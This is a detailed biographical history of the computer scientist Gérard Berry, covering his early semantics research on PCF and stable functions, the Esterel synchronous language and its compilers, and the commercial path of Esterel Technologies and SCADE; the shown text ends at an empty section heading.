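# Gérard Berry: from Esterel to the Collège de France

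## Training and early research on the mathematics of programs, 1968–1984

Gérard Berry, born in December 1948, is a French computer scientist best known for Esterel, a programming language for systems that must react to events in time, such as aircraft controls. He became chief scientist of the company that sold the language, and later the first holder of a permanent chair of computer science at the Collège de France, a public institution in Paris whose lectures are open to everyone. In a warm tribute, *Gérard Berry* (2014), the Société informatique de France credited Esterel and two related French languages, Lustre and Signal, with a major impact throughout the world. Before any of this, Berry spent more than ten years studying what a program means, independently of the machine that runs it.

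### From École polytechnique to Sophia Antipolis

École polytechnique is a French state engineering school with a competitive entrance examination. Its top graduates can join the Corps des mines, a state engineering corps that trains its recruits at the École des mines in Paris. Inria, called IRIA in the 1970s, is the national research institute for computer science and automatic control. Computing itself did not share the prestige of these institutions. Berry recalls that in 1985, physicists and mathematicians on the teaching council of École polytechnique were still asking whether computing was a science or merely a tool.

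Berry entered École polytechnique in 1967 and first came across a computer in 1968. Until then his passion had been chemistry. He told Communications of the ACM that the machine attracted him because it was the opposite of a human being: very fast, very exact and completely stupid. The fullest account of the next few years is his interview with Schafer (2014), in *Entre recherche et industrie, langages et inter-section des sciences*, and much of the detail comes from his memory alone. A lecturer from IBM named Duby taught the first-year students FORTRAN, an early language for scientific calculation. The school's computers did not have electronic memory.

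In 1970 Berry graduated and entered the Corps des mines, where he got on well with the director, Pierre Laffitte, the founder of the Sophia Antipolis science park near Nice. Early on, he and his colleagues developed TIF, a language for processing and querying files, whose modules had names such as *apéritif*, *sportif* and *digestif*. Berry says that the group had more or less invented Excel without noticing, as many others had, though he partly qualifies this because they had magnetic tapes and no screens. The project was too ambitious for its resources, and the group used a computer in Fontainebleau over a slow line.

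Berry qualified as a mines engineer in 1973. Academia Europaea's *Gérard Berry* dates the start of his research career at the École des mines to 1970, while Software Heritage's *Gérard Berry* dates it to 1973. These dates probably don't conflict, because the years between them are the years of his training.

Friends from École polytechnique, among them Philippe Flajolet, urged Berry to go to Jussieu, the Paris campus where Maurice Nivat worked on theoretical computer science. Berry earned a research diploma there, then worked at the École des mines and at IRIA. He completed a third-cycle thesis, the shorter of the two French doctorates of the time, in 1976. He received the higher state doctorate in 1979 at Université Paris VII, under Nivat's supervision. Officially, it was a doctorate in mathematics with a computer science option.

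Good computers were scarce. Under the Plan Calcul, a government programme to build up a French computer industry, researchers had to use the 10070 and the IRIS 80 from the national manufacturer, CII. "We had no computers," Berry told Schafer, "thanks to CII." Researchers abroad used the PDP-10, an American machine. IRCAM, the music research institute of the composer Pierre Boulez, had managed to buy one, and this put Berry in touch with the musicians. Poor hardware may have pushed Berry towards theory, which could be done without a computer, though he does not go so far as to say so.

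In 1977 Berry moved to an École des mines laboratory at Sophia Antipolis, which housed both control theorists and computer scientists, and took on his first doctoral student, Pierre-Louis Curien. The theoretical problem they would both work on already existed by then.

### The gap between programs and their meanings

The lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, is a notation in which everything is a function. The expression λx. x + 1 stands for the function that adds one to its argument. Applying it to 3 means substituting 3 for x, which gives 3 + 1, or 4. Substitution is the calculus's central rule. PCF is a small programming language that extends the lambda calculus with whole numbers, true and false, an if-then-else and an operator for recursion. According to Müller's *On Berry's Conjectures About the Stable Order in PCF* (2012), the idea of PCF goes back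 to the logician Dana Scott in 1969, and theorists have used it as a test case ever since.

There are two ways to define what a PCF program means. An operational semantics gives rules for running it step by step. A denotational semantics, Scott's major contribution, assigns it a mathematical object, usually a function, without reference to a machine. Because some computations never finish, Scott added a third element, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), to the truth values T and F to represent the missing result. It carries less information than T or F. Scott's functions have to be continuous, which means that more information about the input may add to the output but never change what is already there, and that any finite piece of output depends on a finite piece of input.

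Two program fragments are operationally equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any complete program never changes its result. They are denotationally equivalent if Scott's method assigns them the same object. A model in which the two notions coincide is called "fully abstract". Such a model is desirable because it distinguishes two fragments exactly when running some program can reveal a difference between them.

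Plotkin (1977) showed that Scott's model of PCF is not fully abstract. The trouble comes from a function called parallel or, which answers T as soon as either input is T, even if the other never arrives:

- por(T, ⊥) = T and por(⊥, T) = T
- por(F, F) = F
- por(F, ⊥) = ⊥ and por(⊥, F) = ⊥

Panangaden (2015) points out in *A "Book" proof that parallel convergence tester cannot implement parallel or* that the remaining values follow from the rule that more input never removes output. Parallel or is continuous, so Scott's model contains it. But PCF runs one step at a time, so a PCF program for parallel or would have to look at one input first. If it starts with the left input and that input never arrives, it waits forever, even though the right one may be T. Starting with the right input fails in the same way.

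Plotkin's counterexample shows that an extra function in the model can cause problems even if no program ever uses it. Consider two programs, M₀ and M₁, each of which takes a function g as its argument. Both check that g(T, ⊥) = T, that g(⊥, T) = T and that g(F, F) = F. If g passes, M₀ returns 0 and M₁ returns 1; otherwise both run forever. No function that can be written in PCF passes all three checks, so M₀ and M₁ behave identically in every program. Scott's model, however, includes parallel or, which does pass them, so M₀ and M₁ give different answers in the model. As Plotkin observed, a proof system built on such a model may fail to prove equivalences that are fairly easy to see by other means.

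Plotkin's own solution was to add a parallel operation to PCF, which makes Scott's model fully abstract. The original, sequential language still had no matching model. Robin Milner, who also worked in Edinburgh, proved in the same year that PCF has exactly one fully abstract model of the appropriate kind. As Curien explains in *Definability and full abstraction*, Milner built it out of the programs themselves, by merging those that behave alike. Because this construction describes the meanings of programs in terms of the programs themselves, it reveals very little about what the model contains. Berry told Schafer that Milner had shown there was a unique model without saying what it was made of. Berry worked on this question for eight years.

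### Stable functions

Scott's model contains too many functions, so Berry proposed stability as a property that real programs have and parallel or lacks. A function is stable if, for any input and any piece of the resulting output, there is a single smallest part of the input that is enough to produce that piece.

Parallel or fails this test on the input (T, T). Either T alone is enough to give T, so the input has no single smallest part that determines the answer. An ordinary "or" passes if it reads its left input first. It returns T on (T, ⊥) and on (F, T), but no input can contain both, because they contradict each other in the first position.

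The same condition can be written as an equation. A stable function f satisfies f(a ⊓ b) = f(a) ⊓ f(b) whenever some input contains both a and b, where a ⊓ b is the information that a and b have in common. The function por violates this equation when a = (T, ⊥) and b = (⊥, T), because por(a ⊓ b) = por(⊥, ⊥) = ⊥ but por(a) ⊓ por(b) = T. Berry proved that all the functions in Milner's model satisfy the equation, so the restriction to stable functions excludes no function needed to model PCF.

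In PCF a function can take another function as its argument. To allow this with stable functions, Berry had to change what it means for one function to be "less defined" than another. In the usual order, f is below g if f(x) is below g(x) for every x. Berry's stable order also requires that g never produce an output from less input than f needs for the same output. Suppose f returns T only when its input is T, while g returns T without reading its input. Then f is below g in the usual order but not in the stable one. But the new model no longer respected the old order, and it contained elements that Scott's did not. Berry responded with structures that carry both orders, and in his 1979 thesis he made two conjectures about how they behave inside Milner's model.

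Both are false, as Müller showed more than thirty years later, although they hold for a restricted PCF with a single basic value. Müller had found one of the counterexamples around 1990 but left it unpublished, and he knows of nobody else who worked on the problem. The likely reason is that Berry never turned the thesis into a journal article and copies were hard to get. Most readers would have had to rely on the condensed version in Berry, Curien and Levy (1983), *Full abstraction for sequential languages*, which omits most of the proofs.

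A more basic problem came to light much earlier, and it was Berry who noticed it. Consider a function of three inputs that answers T in the following cases, and whenever an input extends one of them, but otherwise gives no answer:

| First input | Second input | Third input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | ⊥ | T |
| F | ⊥ | T | T |
| ⊥ | T | F | T |

Any two of these rows contradict each other in one position. The top two differ in the first, the bottom two in the third, and the top and bottom in the second. No input can therefore contain two of the rows, so the smallest part of an input sufficient to determine the answer is always unique, and the function is stable. No sequential program computes it, however, because such a program has to read one position first, and whichever it reads, there is a row where that position is missing and the answer should still be T. Stability is necessary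 for sequentiality, but this example shows that it is not sufficient.

Theorists call this function Gustave, apparently a name for Berry, judging by Curien's slides *Condorcet meets Gustave* (2022). Condorcet was an eighteenth-century theorist of voting. In an election, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. If each candidate's results against A, B and C are written as a row, with T for a win, F for a loss and ⊥ where a candidate would face itself, the rows are exactly those of the table. The vote has no overall winner, just as the function has no safe first input.

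### Sequential algorithms and the CDS language

Jean Vuillemin had already defined a sequential function as one where, at each stage, there must be some input without which the computation cannot go on. This definition works for functions of plain data but, in its original form, fails when functions take other functions as arguments. According to Curien (2022), in *Sequential algorithms "from the source"*, Berry got around this by no longer taking functions as the meanings of programs. An algorithm, in the sense that Berry and Curien worked out in 1979, is a function together with a choice of which input to read next. For example, one algorithm for addition reads the left number first and another reads the right number first, and the two count as distinct although they compute the same sums.

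Sequential algorithms dealt with parallel or and with Gustave, but they did not solve Milner's problem. PCF programs cannot tell the two additions apart, since both run forever if either number is missing, so the model again makes distinctions that no program can detect. Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria (2000) seem right to say, in *Full Abstraction for PCF*, that sequential algorithms give a good analysis of sequential computation but lose its purely functional character, while Scott's model has the opposite fault. Abramsky and colleagues found their own solution in 1993, as did Martin Hyland and Luke Ong independently, by treating a program as a strategy in a game of questions and answers. Ralph Loader later proved that no mechanical procedure can decide whether two PCF programs are equivalent, even with truth values as the only basic data, so no solution can provide the kind of finite,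 computable description one might have hoped for.

Berry did not reach the goal, but ideas from these attempts became important in later research. Jean-Yves Girard independently rediscovered stable functions, and Curien traces linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, back to the stable model. Curien also credits counterexamples to the sequential-algorithm model with influencing the game model of Abramsky and colleagues.

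Like Plotkin, Berry and Curien had looked for a language to fit their model. They described the result, CDS, in *Theory and practice of sequential algorithms* (Berry and Curien, 1983). CDS is named after "concrete data structures", a notion of Gilles Kahn and Plotkin in which data consist of cells that a computation fills with values, and some cells become available only once others are full. A CDS program responds to a request for an output cell either by reading an input cell or by delivering a value. A program for left addition, for example, reads the first number, reads the second and delivers the sum. Curien (2002), in *Playful, streamlike computation*, explains that because the order of reading is part of a program's meaning, a user could explore the meaning of any program interactively, even one that takes functions as arguments. The model was fully abstract for the core of the language.

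Matthieu Devin, Annie Ressouche and a colleague named Montagnac worked on CDS with them. Curien remarks that its development ended in the 1980s.

Berry had moved on by then. He told Communications of the ACM that his mathematical period ended in 1982, but told Schafer that his work on semantics went on until about 1984, so it must have overlapped with his next subject. He left partly because of diminishing returns. There comes a moment, he said, when you feel that you are getting to the end of a problem and each further effort yields less. He also left because the laboratory could at last get usable computers, which made programming interesting again. Control theorists worked down the corridor, and Berry decided that the future of computing lay inside physical objects and that programming those would be more fun than programming the factorial function. The first such object was a small robot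 car.

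## The Esterel language, 1982–2000

### A robot car and many kinds of time

In 1982 two of Berry's colleagues at Sophia Antipolis, Jean-Paul Marmorat and Jean-Paul Rigault, were designing a miniature car for a race organised by the magazine *Micro Systèmes*. Each car had to drive itself round an unfamiliar circuit. Marmorat was a control theorist, and Rigault knew both control theory and computing. *The Esterel v5 Language Primer* (Berry, 2000) says that the usual programming languages did not let them write the car's control the way they thought about it.

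Most of those languages suited programs that take in data, compute a result and stop, such as a payroll program. Others, such as Ada, could run several activities in parallel, but they grew out of work on operating systems, where the computer responds to its users when it can. A car on a track needs a reactive system, one that keeps responding at the pace its surroundings set. The parallel languages had serious faults for this use. The same inputs could produce different outputs on different runs, response times were not guaranteed, and the programmer had little control over when an activity started or stopped. Berry told Communications of the ACM that when programmers dealt with time at all, they mostly meant how long a computation took, not the time of the process under control.

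Marmorat and Rigault drafted a small language with statements for waiting and for interrupting. They also decided that the repetition of any event could serve as a unit of time. As Berry put it to Schafer, metres and turns of the wheel could be counted in the same way as seconds. The primer illustrates this with a school problem. A driver travelling at 100 km/h sees an obstacle 50 metres ahead, takes a tenth of a second to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². The driver's timing constraint is 50 metres, whether or not the car can stop within that distance (it can't, since stopping takes about 80 metres). Because the language treats metres and seconds alike, a program that counts centimetres per second also computes seconds per centimetre if the programmer swaps its two inputs.

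In Berry's telling, the car had wild algorithms for cutting corners, fierce acceleration and disc brakes. It was good in bends but poor on the straight, and the track turned out to be mostly straight. It left the road with a hard tuning but finished second with a soft one. On a slow trial lap it had recorded a photographer's flash, and on the next lap it braked sharply at the same spot while racing down the straight, which saved it. The winner was a simpler analogue car, built by teenagers, that ran at constant speed with its nose to the ground.

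### Reacting in zero time

Berry, who was still working on the lambda calculus, tried to make mathematical sense of his colleagues' draft. The synchronous hypothesis made this possible. Under it, programmers assume that their program reacts to each event in zero time, as if the computer were infinitely fast. Berry described the idea to Communications of the ACM as his own, but told Schafer that "we" had it.

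Control theorists already made this assumption. When they write zₜ = xₜ + zₜ₋₁, they do not ask how long the addition takes. Computer scientists objected that real computers take time to compute, and those of the early 1980s were slow. Berry replied that a program only has to be as fast as the process it controls. If a sensor delivers an event every ten milliseconds and the program's slowest reaction takes two, each output is ready before the next event arrives, and the program behaves as its author imagined.

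The primer compares this hypothesis to Newtonian astronomy, which treats planets as points and gravity as instantaneous. That model is false in detail, but it makes orbits computable, and its error is small enough to estimate. In programming, the equivalent of estimating the error is checking that the slowest reaction is fast enough on the chosen machine. The hypothesis leaves this check until after compilation. Design tools can compute the delay for circuits, but the check is much harder for software because modern processors vary in speed from one moment to the next. Berry concedes this, adding that hand-written machine code has the same problem.

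Under the synchronous hypothesis, every parallel part of a program reacts to the same event in the same instant, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. This predictability is close to a minimum requirement for an aircraft. Berry (2018), in *Résumé général du cours 2017-2018, « Esterel de A à Z »*, recalls that colleagues long considered the hypothesis iconoclastic because the field tended to equate parallel programs with processes that run at their own unpredictable speeds.

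Sabine Moisan, who worked on the first version with Berry and Jacques Camerini, came up with the name Esterel. The Estérel is a small range of red mountains between Cannes and Saint-Raphaël, and the end of its name sounds a little like *temps réel*, French for "real time". The first paper on the language, by Berry, Moisan and Rigault, appeared in 1983.

### ABRO

The standard introduction to Esterel is a program called ABRO. Its task is to emit O as soon as both A and B have arrived, and to start again whenever R arrives. All four are signals, which are either present or absent at each instant. The body of the program is:

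```
loop
  [ await A || await B ];
  emit O
each R
```

The two bars mean "in parallel". Both waits start together, and the parallel statement ends when the later of them ends. The semicolon passes control to `emit O` in that same instant, without any delay. The last line is an example of preemption: when R arrives, it cuts off whatever is going on inside the loop and starts the loop afresh. A run might go as follows:

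| Instant | Inputs present | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (start-up) | none |
| 2 | A | none |
| 3 | B | O |
| 4 | R | none |
| 5 | A and B | O |
| 6 | none | none |
| 7 | A, B and R | none |

At instant 2 the first wait ends and the second continues. B ends the second wait at instant 3, so the program emits O immediately. It would then ignore any further A or B, but R restarts it at instant 4. At instant 5 both waits end, and the program again has nothing to do until the next R, which comes at instant 7 and starts two new waits. The A and B that arrive with it do not end these waits, because `await` ignores signals present in the instant when it starts. If the old waits had still been active, R would have discarded them before they could react.

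Engineers often wrote such controllers as automata, diagrams of states joined by arrows. In the diagram for ABRO, R must appear eight times and O three times, while each appears once in the Esterel program. An automaton waiting for n independent signals needs a state for every combination of signals already received, or 2ⁿ states (1,024 for ten signals), whereas an Esterel program needs only one more `await` for each additional signal.

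Preemption still demands care because its rules, though precise, are hardly intuitive. Suppose a speedometer counts centimetres until a second has passed, reports the count and starts again. If a centimetre and a second arrive in the same instant, the obvious program loses the centimetre, because the old count stops before including it and the new count ignores signals present at its start. The keyword `weak` lets the old count include the centimetre before stopping, while `immediate` makes the new count include it. With both keywords, the program counts the centimetre twice.

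### Programs that contradict themselves

As Berry put it in *Esterel de A à Z* (2018), instant control and communication simplify programming but not the semantics. An output signal is present in an instant exactly when the program emits it in that instant, and every part of the program can see it immediately. A program can therefore react to its own output. Here is the simplest way for this to go wrong:

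`present O else emit O end`

If O is absent, the program emits it, so O is present. If O is present, the program emits nothing, so O is absent. As with the liar's "I am lying", neither assumption holds. A second program has the opposite fault:

`present O then emit O end`

The program emits O exactly when O is present, so it has two consistent behaviours, one with O present and one with O absent, and there is no basis for choosing between them.

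In *The Constructive Semantics of Pure Esterel*, Berry (2002) rejects the rule that a program is valid if it has exactly one consistent behaviour, because the rule accepts programs that make no sense as instructions. One example is `present O then emit O else emit O end`. Its only consistent behaviour has O present, since both branches emit it. But the program is supposed to test O before emitting it, and here the result of the test depends on the later emission. The rule also takes a lot of computation to apply, since the obvious method tries every combination of present and absent signals.

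Berry's alternative, constructive semantics, determines the status of signals without guessing. At the start of an instant, every signal except the inputs is unknown. A signal becomes present once the program must emit it, and absent once the program cannot emit it. A test blocks until the status of its signal is known. In all three programs above, O starts as unknown and the test blocks, so the analysis can neither establish that the program must emit O nor rule it out. It therefore rejects all three for the same reason, whether they have no consistent behaviour, two or one.

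Esterel's constructive semantics is close to Berry's earlier work. "Unknown" corresponds to Scott's ⊥, and as with Scott's functions, new information never changes a value already established. Parallel or, which no sequential program can compute, reappears as the constructive rule for "X or Y". An electrical or-gate can compute it, because a 1 on one input makes the output settle at 1 whatever happens on the other.

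The three programs correspond to circuits whose output feeds back into them, with the equations O = not O, O = O, and O = O or not O. The first is an inverter connected to itself, which never settles. In ordinary logic the third must equal 1, but with some gate and wire delays, the voltage in a real circuit never stabilises. Berry guessed that a circuit with loops passes the constructive test exactly when all its wires settle within a bounded time, whatever the delays. Tom Shiple proved this, building on work by Brzozowski and Seger. Since the translation from Esterel to circuits preserves constructiveness, a program is constructive exactly when its circuit settles. This physical basis justifies the definition better than any appeal to what programmers intend.

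Loops that settle are useful. Berry's example is a ring of stations that share a communication line. In each instant, one station holds a token and has the first right to use the line. If it has nothing to send, it passes that right to the next station, and so on round the ring. As written, every station depends on the one before it, which forms a loop, but in any instant the station with the token can decide without waiting for its neighbour, so the loop settles.

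Two earlier drafts of the 2002 text contained subtle errors in the theory's rules. Delphine Terrasse found one of them while trying to prove the circuit translation correct with Coq, a program that checks proofs. Neither the translation nor the compiler contained that error.

### From automata to circuits

By the time this theory was ready, Berry's group had been writing compilers for more than a decade. The first ones treated the work left after a reaction as a program itself. After ABRO receives A, for example, it still has to wait for B and emit O, and to restart on R. The compiler worked out the remaining program for each possible input, then did the same for each result until no new programs appeared. Each distinct remaining program became a state of an automaton. Brzozowski had devised this method for simpler expressions, and Berry rediscovered it. Berry's doctoral student Laurent Cosserat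 used it in a prototype, V1.

Berry and Philippe Couronné wrote the first real compiler, V2, in 1985. Berry told Schafer that he had no taste for prototypes and wanted to fly on the code. But V2 stored a whole program text for every state and ran out of memory on larger programs. Georges Gonthier, another of Berry's doctoral students, who later became famous for a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, replaced the texts with short strings of bits, which was orders of magnitude more efficient. He also devised a finer analysis of which loops were harmless. A team of six used this work to write V3 in 1987 and 1988.

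V3 quickly produced automata that ran fast, but it could not make them small. A program that waits for ten independent signals has 1,024 states, no matter how compactly the compiler stores each one. Large-scale users ran into this limit.

Berry found the solution while working on circuit design. In 1989 he became a consultant at the Paris research laboratory of Digital Equipment, an American computer maker, where Jean Vuillemin's team was building a machine out of reprogrammable circuits. The team found the control parts of its circuits painful to write by hand and thought that Esterel might help. Berry worked out how to translate each Esterel statement directly into gates and registers, the small memory cells of a circuit. He told Schafer that his group had been making circuits without knowing it. Ten waits need about ten registers, which can represent all 1,024 combinations without anyone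 having to list them, so the circuit grows roughly in proportion to the number of signals. A program that simulates the circuit can also run as ordinary software.

Two companies, CISI Ingénierie and Ilog, had just turned V3 into a commercial product when Berry had to tell them that everything needed to change. The simulated circuit ran more slowly than a V3 automaton, so the group kept automata as an option.

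V4, the first compiler based on circuits, came out in 1992 and rejected every program with a loop, including harmless ones that V3 had accepted. Users were unhappy. The primer admits, with some humour, that the group failed to convince them that their own bad habits were to blame, and that the users instead convinced the group that safe loops are natural. Sharad Malik's paper on circuits with loops then pointed towards constructive semantics, which V5 implemented. Berry's 2018 history claims that each new semantics accepted more programs than the last without changing what any program did. V4 plainly did not accept more programs than V3, but V5 accepted everything that either had accepted.

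According to the primer, V5 still had weaknesses. Programmers had to define all but the simplest data in another language, such as C, and Esterel's module system needed a thorough redesign before it could handle very large programs.

### Proofs, partners and money

Circuits also made Esterel programs easier to verify. Early tools from Robert de Simone's group simplified and drew a program's automaton, so they had the same size problem as the automata. At Digital's laboratory, Jean-Christophe Madre, Olivier Coudert and Hervé Touati were working with binary decision diagrams, which represent a yes-or-no function of many bits as a series of questions and include identical parts only once. A single diagram can often describe a huge set of states compactly, so a verifier can compute every state that a program could reach and check that none breaks a given rule, without going through them one by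 one. The technique came from circuit design, and Berry saw that it should work equally well on software written in Esterel.

Dassault Aviation, which was developing the Rafale fighter, wanted proofs as well as tests. Its link with the group was Emmanuel Ledinot, who had studied under Berry at Jussieu. According to Berry, Dassault used V3 intensively for various critical parts of the aircraft and later used V5 on a large scale. A 2000 article on Esterel in avionics software, listed among Berry's publications at Academia Europaea, is further evidence of the company's involvement. He wrote it with Ledinot and Eric Nassor, both of Dassault. It is less clear how much of the Rafale's software came from Esterel.

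Bell Labs, the American telephone research laboratory, became involved in the late 1980s. Gonthier joined Ravi Sethi's team there and built optimisers for Esterel that were used in telephone exchange protocols. Other early users included robotics engineers and the French electronics company Thomson. In his slides, however, Berry (2006) describes 1995 to 2000 as a period of maturation and industrial experiment, with expansion only afterwards.

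Esterel was the oldest of three French synchronous languages. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs developed Lustre in Grenoble, and Paul Le Guernic and Albert Benveniste developed Signal in Rennes. All three teams combined computing with control theory and adopted the synchronous hypothesis, but they applied it to different work. Esterel suits control that moves through distinct phases, such as lowering an aircraft's landing gear. Lustre describes steady transformations of data streams, which suits the control laws that steer the aircraft. Signal is more general and more complex, and works best for signal processing. Lustre could ban instantaneous loops because its users rarely needed them, and the ban made its compilers easier to certify. It became the basis of SCADE, an industrial toolset for safety-critical software. The early Esterel and Lustre tools shared code. Berry told Schafer that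 the three groups had the same ideas and that the rest of the world largely ignored them.

In the 1990s Berry turned increasingly to circuits and to the United States, where he spent much time at Berkeley. Cadence and Synopsys, which make chip design software, became interested around 1993 to 1995. Cadence signed a collaboration agreement, Synopsys bought a licence for the source code, and the chip maker Intel followed.

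Two lightly managed research groupings of the CNRS, the French national research agency, had funded Berry's early work. In his speech accepting the agency's gold medal, *Discours de Gérard Berry, Médaille d'or du CNRS*, Berry (2014) said that by the late 1990s his laboratory was receiving yearly cheques of $70,000 from Intel, $50,000 from Cadence and $30,000 from Synopsys. He consulted for all three companies. The money came with almost no paperwork, and they asked for research they did not know how to do themselves rather than solutions to their immediate problems. Berry told Schafer that the arrangement, which he dated to 1998–2001, suited him perfectly.

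## Esterel Technologies and safety-critical software, 2000–2009

### Leaving research

When Berry sold Synopsys its source licence, in about 1994 or 1995, he asked the company's vice-president whether they liked having French people there. The vice-president said yes, because the French were good at mathematics and programming and were not competitors. Berry told Schafer that the remark stuck in his throat and determined what he did next. Berry is the only source for the story, but he was already telling a version of it before Esterel Technologies existed. In *Logiciels*, a talk to a management seminar in Paris, Berry (1996) attributed the same opinion of Europeans to Americans in general.

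Simulog, Inria's first start-up, had taken over the commercial development of Esterel, but by Berry's account the business was barely getting by. Around 1999 he decided that it needed to grow. Simulog's new head, Éric Bantegnie, then chose to set up a separate company for Esterel. Berry dates Esterel Technologies to 2000. *Eric Bantegnie*, a biography published by Kalray, where Bantegnie sits on the supervisory board, gives autumn 1999, perhaps the date of the decision to found the company.

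Berry wanted to stay a researcher and would have preferred a joint venture between research and industry. That fell through for reasons he calls stupid, so he took leave and became the company's chief scientist. He held the post from 2001 to 2009, according to the CV printed with Berry (2019), in *Où va l'informatique ?*. The Société informatique de France calls him a co-founder, though Berry says the initiative was Bantegnie's.

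Esterel Technologies' shareholders included its managers, Inria, Intel and venture capital funds, and Dassault and Thomson were already customers. Berry (2014) writes in *Esterel et SCADE, de la recherche à l'industrie* that the people at the first meeting discussed what would cause the company to fail, and when, and that everyone had a different answer.

### Esterel V7 and the chip designers

A circuit has control paths, which determine when things happen, and data paths, which do the arithmetic. Esterel V5 was weak on data, so Berry and Michael Kishinevsky of Intel designed Esterel V7 to describe both. Its tools could turn one source text into C, for simulation or software, and into Verilog or VHDL, the standard hardware description languages. Berry also mentions a debugger and a formal verifier from the Swedish company Prover Technologies.

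About 15 people developed the language's compiler and programming environment. Berry told Communications of the ACM that he could never have done V7 in research because it was too hard. He said that people in a company have no research of their own to publish and can concentrate on the software. They also have customers, and he told Schafer that building a tool is much easier without real users.

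Chip designers settle the general architecture, then the detailed organisation, then the logic. After that they add test circuitry, place and connect the components, and order the masks, the patterns used to print the chip. Masks cost a million dollars, according to Berry's slides, so a mistake that isn't caught before then is expensive. The slides list Word, Visio and C as the usual tools for the detailed organisation. With V7, designers could instead write a description they could run, check and compile into a circuit.

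Berry claimed that the resulting circuits were faster and used less silicon than hand-designed ones, and that proofs of correctness avoided many bugs. An early trial at Intel, on part of the SATA link between a computer and its disks, had produced an efficient circuit and exposed a bug. He gives no measurements, and the comparison with hand design is his own.

Esterel Technologies found it harder to convince customers than to build the technology. Berry found the hardware industry very conservative, which was partly justified because a new design method puts a whole chip at risk. Sales meetings failed over the question "Why a new language?" Berry says engineers in English-speaking countries would hardly consider anything that did not look like C, and Esterel looked more like Ada. His slides show the same program side by side in both styles, and the difference is mostly punctuation. Customers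 also wanted to know how solid the company was, where they would find trained engineers and what return they would get. The company told them they would spend longer on design but less time on verification, which was a poor answer for people who thought their current method was good enough. Berry concluded that such customers would only buy a remedy for a problem they already knew they had.

He took his explanation from Geoffrey Moore's book *Crossing the Chasm*. Enthusiasts like a technology for its own sake and forgive its faults. Visionaries take risks to get ahead of competitors, while pragmatists, who have most of the money, buy what other pragmatists have already tried. An argument that wins over one group may put off another. Enthusiasts were easy to find because they went to the same conferences as Berry.

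The company made some progress in the market. Up to 2004 it worked mainly with enthusiasts at Intel, Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics. Larger trials followed, including at NXP, the former chip division of Philips. V7 also gained support for circuits with several clocks. Between 2006 and 2008 Texas Instruments signed a major contract covering memory controllers and video data transfers, and STMicroelectronics used the language for the network that connects the parts of a chip. In Esterel EDA Technologies' *Esterel Studio, adopted at STMicroelectronics, enhances productive design for STBus and STNoC*, Gunther Siegel, the technical head of the V7 tools, said his team had quickly developed the features STMicroelectronics needed. A working group to make V7 an IEEE standard had eighteen experts from fourteen organisations, according to Esterel EDA Technologies' *Esterel Studio 6.1 brings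 first Verification Methodology Handbook to ESL Synthesis*.

### How the hardware line ended

The company was negotiating with an American firm when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Berry says that everything in the electronics industry froze and that this killed the hardware business. Its subsidiary, Esterel EDA Technologies, closed in March 2009.

That August the Californian company Synfora bought the V7 tools to complement its own product, which turned C programs into circuits. Synfora (2009) said Esterel had been used in more than 50 production designs at STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments, NXP and Intel. As the buyer, Synfora had reason to quote a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that V7 had moved well beyond experiments.

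In June 2010 Synopsys announced that it had acquired the technology, engineering resources and other assets of Synfora, which it described as a provider of tools for C and C++. Berry's language thus passed to Synopsys, whose vice-president had earlier told him that the French were not competitors. Berry says that Synopsys then shelved V7, apparently for good, and that he no longer has access to it.

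The banking crisis probably isn't the whole explanation, since the company's software business survived it. Berry says the company struggled for a long time to reach the bulk of the market, and V7 had only just begun to win pragmatic customers when funding stopped.

### SCADE, from Grenoble to Synopsys

In the mid-1980s Paul Caspi, one of the creators of Lustre, worked directly with engineers at Merlin Gerin, which made safety systems for nuclear power stations. This produced SAGA, a design tool based on Lustre. The aircraft maker Aérospatiale had a similar but less formal tool, SAO. A French software company, Verilog (no relation to the hardware language), combined the two into SCADE. *The Synchronous Language Lustre*, from Verimag, the laboratory where the language was developed, dates Lustre's transfer to industry to 1993. The Swedish company Telelogic later bought Verilog, and Berry says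 that SCADE's development and sales then stagnated.

Esterel Technologies bought SCADE from Telelogic in 2001, though Berry twice gives the date as 2003. Telelogic (2001) announced the sale, its fourth such sale that year, on 30 October, with effect from 1 November. The price was €1.4 million in cash, plus up to €1.1 million depending on how the product did. Berry's recollection that his company got SCADE cheaply is more plausible than his date.

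SCADE avoided most of the objections that V7 met. Control engineers already drew their systems as block diagrams, and SCADE let them continue. They also clearly needed verification, because aviation authorities require certification before an aircraft can be sold, whereas for chip designers better verification was one possible saving among others. Under the DO-178B standard, an independent authority examines how a company developed its software, including its reviews, its tests and the checks on those tests. Lustre's compiler can itself meet the standard, which makes it much quicker to recertify a program after a change.

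Esterel Technologies soon split its work between SCADE for software and Esterel for hardware. SCADE 6 brought some of Esterel's ideas into the software line by letting engineers combine Lustre's block diagrams with state machines in one model. The company also bought Thomson's tool for designing cockpit displays. Berry lists flight control, braking, anti-icing, alarms and cockpit screens among SCADE's uses in the Airbus A380. Esterel Technologies (2003) claimed that Airbus had already halved its design cycle for the A340-600's secondary flight controls, but this figure needs some caution because it comes from the seller.

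In May 2012 the American simulation company Ansys agreed to buy Esterel Technologies for about €42 million. Esterel Technologies had about 80 employees, 230 customers and 2011 revenue of roughly €15 million (ANSYS, 2012). Berry put the number of customers at 250 in an interview published in January 2014, which may be a later figure. The deal closed on 1 August at $58.2 million, according to ANSYS's *Form 10-K*, but that included $13.1 million in cash that Esterel Technologies already held, so the net price was about $45 million. Berry called it one more start-up that became American because it had succeeded.

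Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys on 17 July 2025 (Ghazi, 2025, *Synopsys and Ansys Are Now United*), which brought both of Esterel Technologies' product lines under the same owner. SCADE, unlike V7, is still in use. *Advancing Embedded Software With 2026 R1 SCADE and Scade One Solutions* (Carter, 2026) describes new versions of SCADE and of a newer product, Scade One, which can import models from Simulink, a widely used simulation tool. Gunther Siegel, who once ran the technical side of the V7 tools, is the SCADE line's director at Synopsys.

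### Can a program have a probability of failure?

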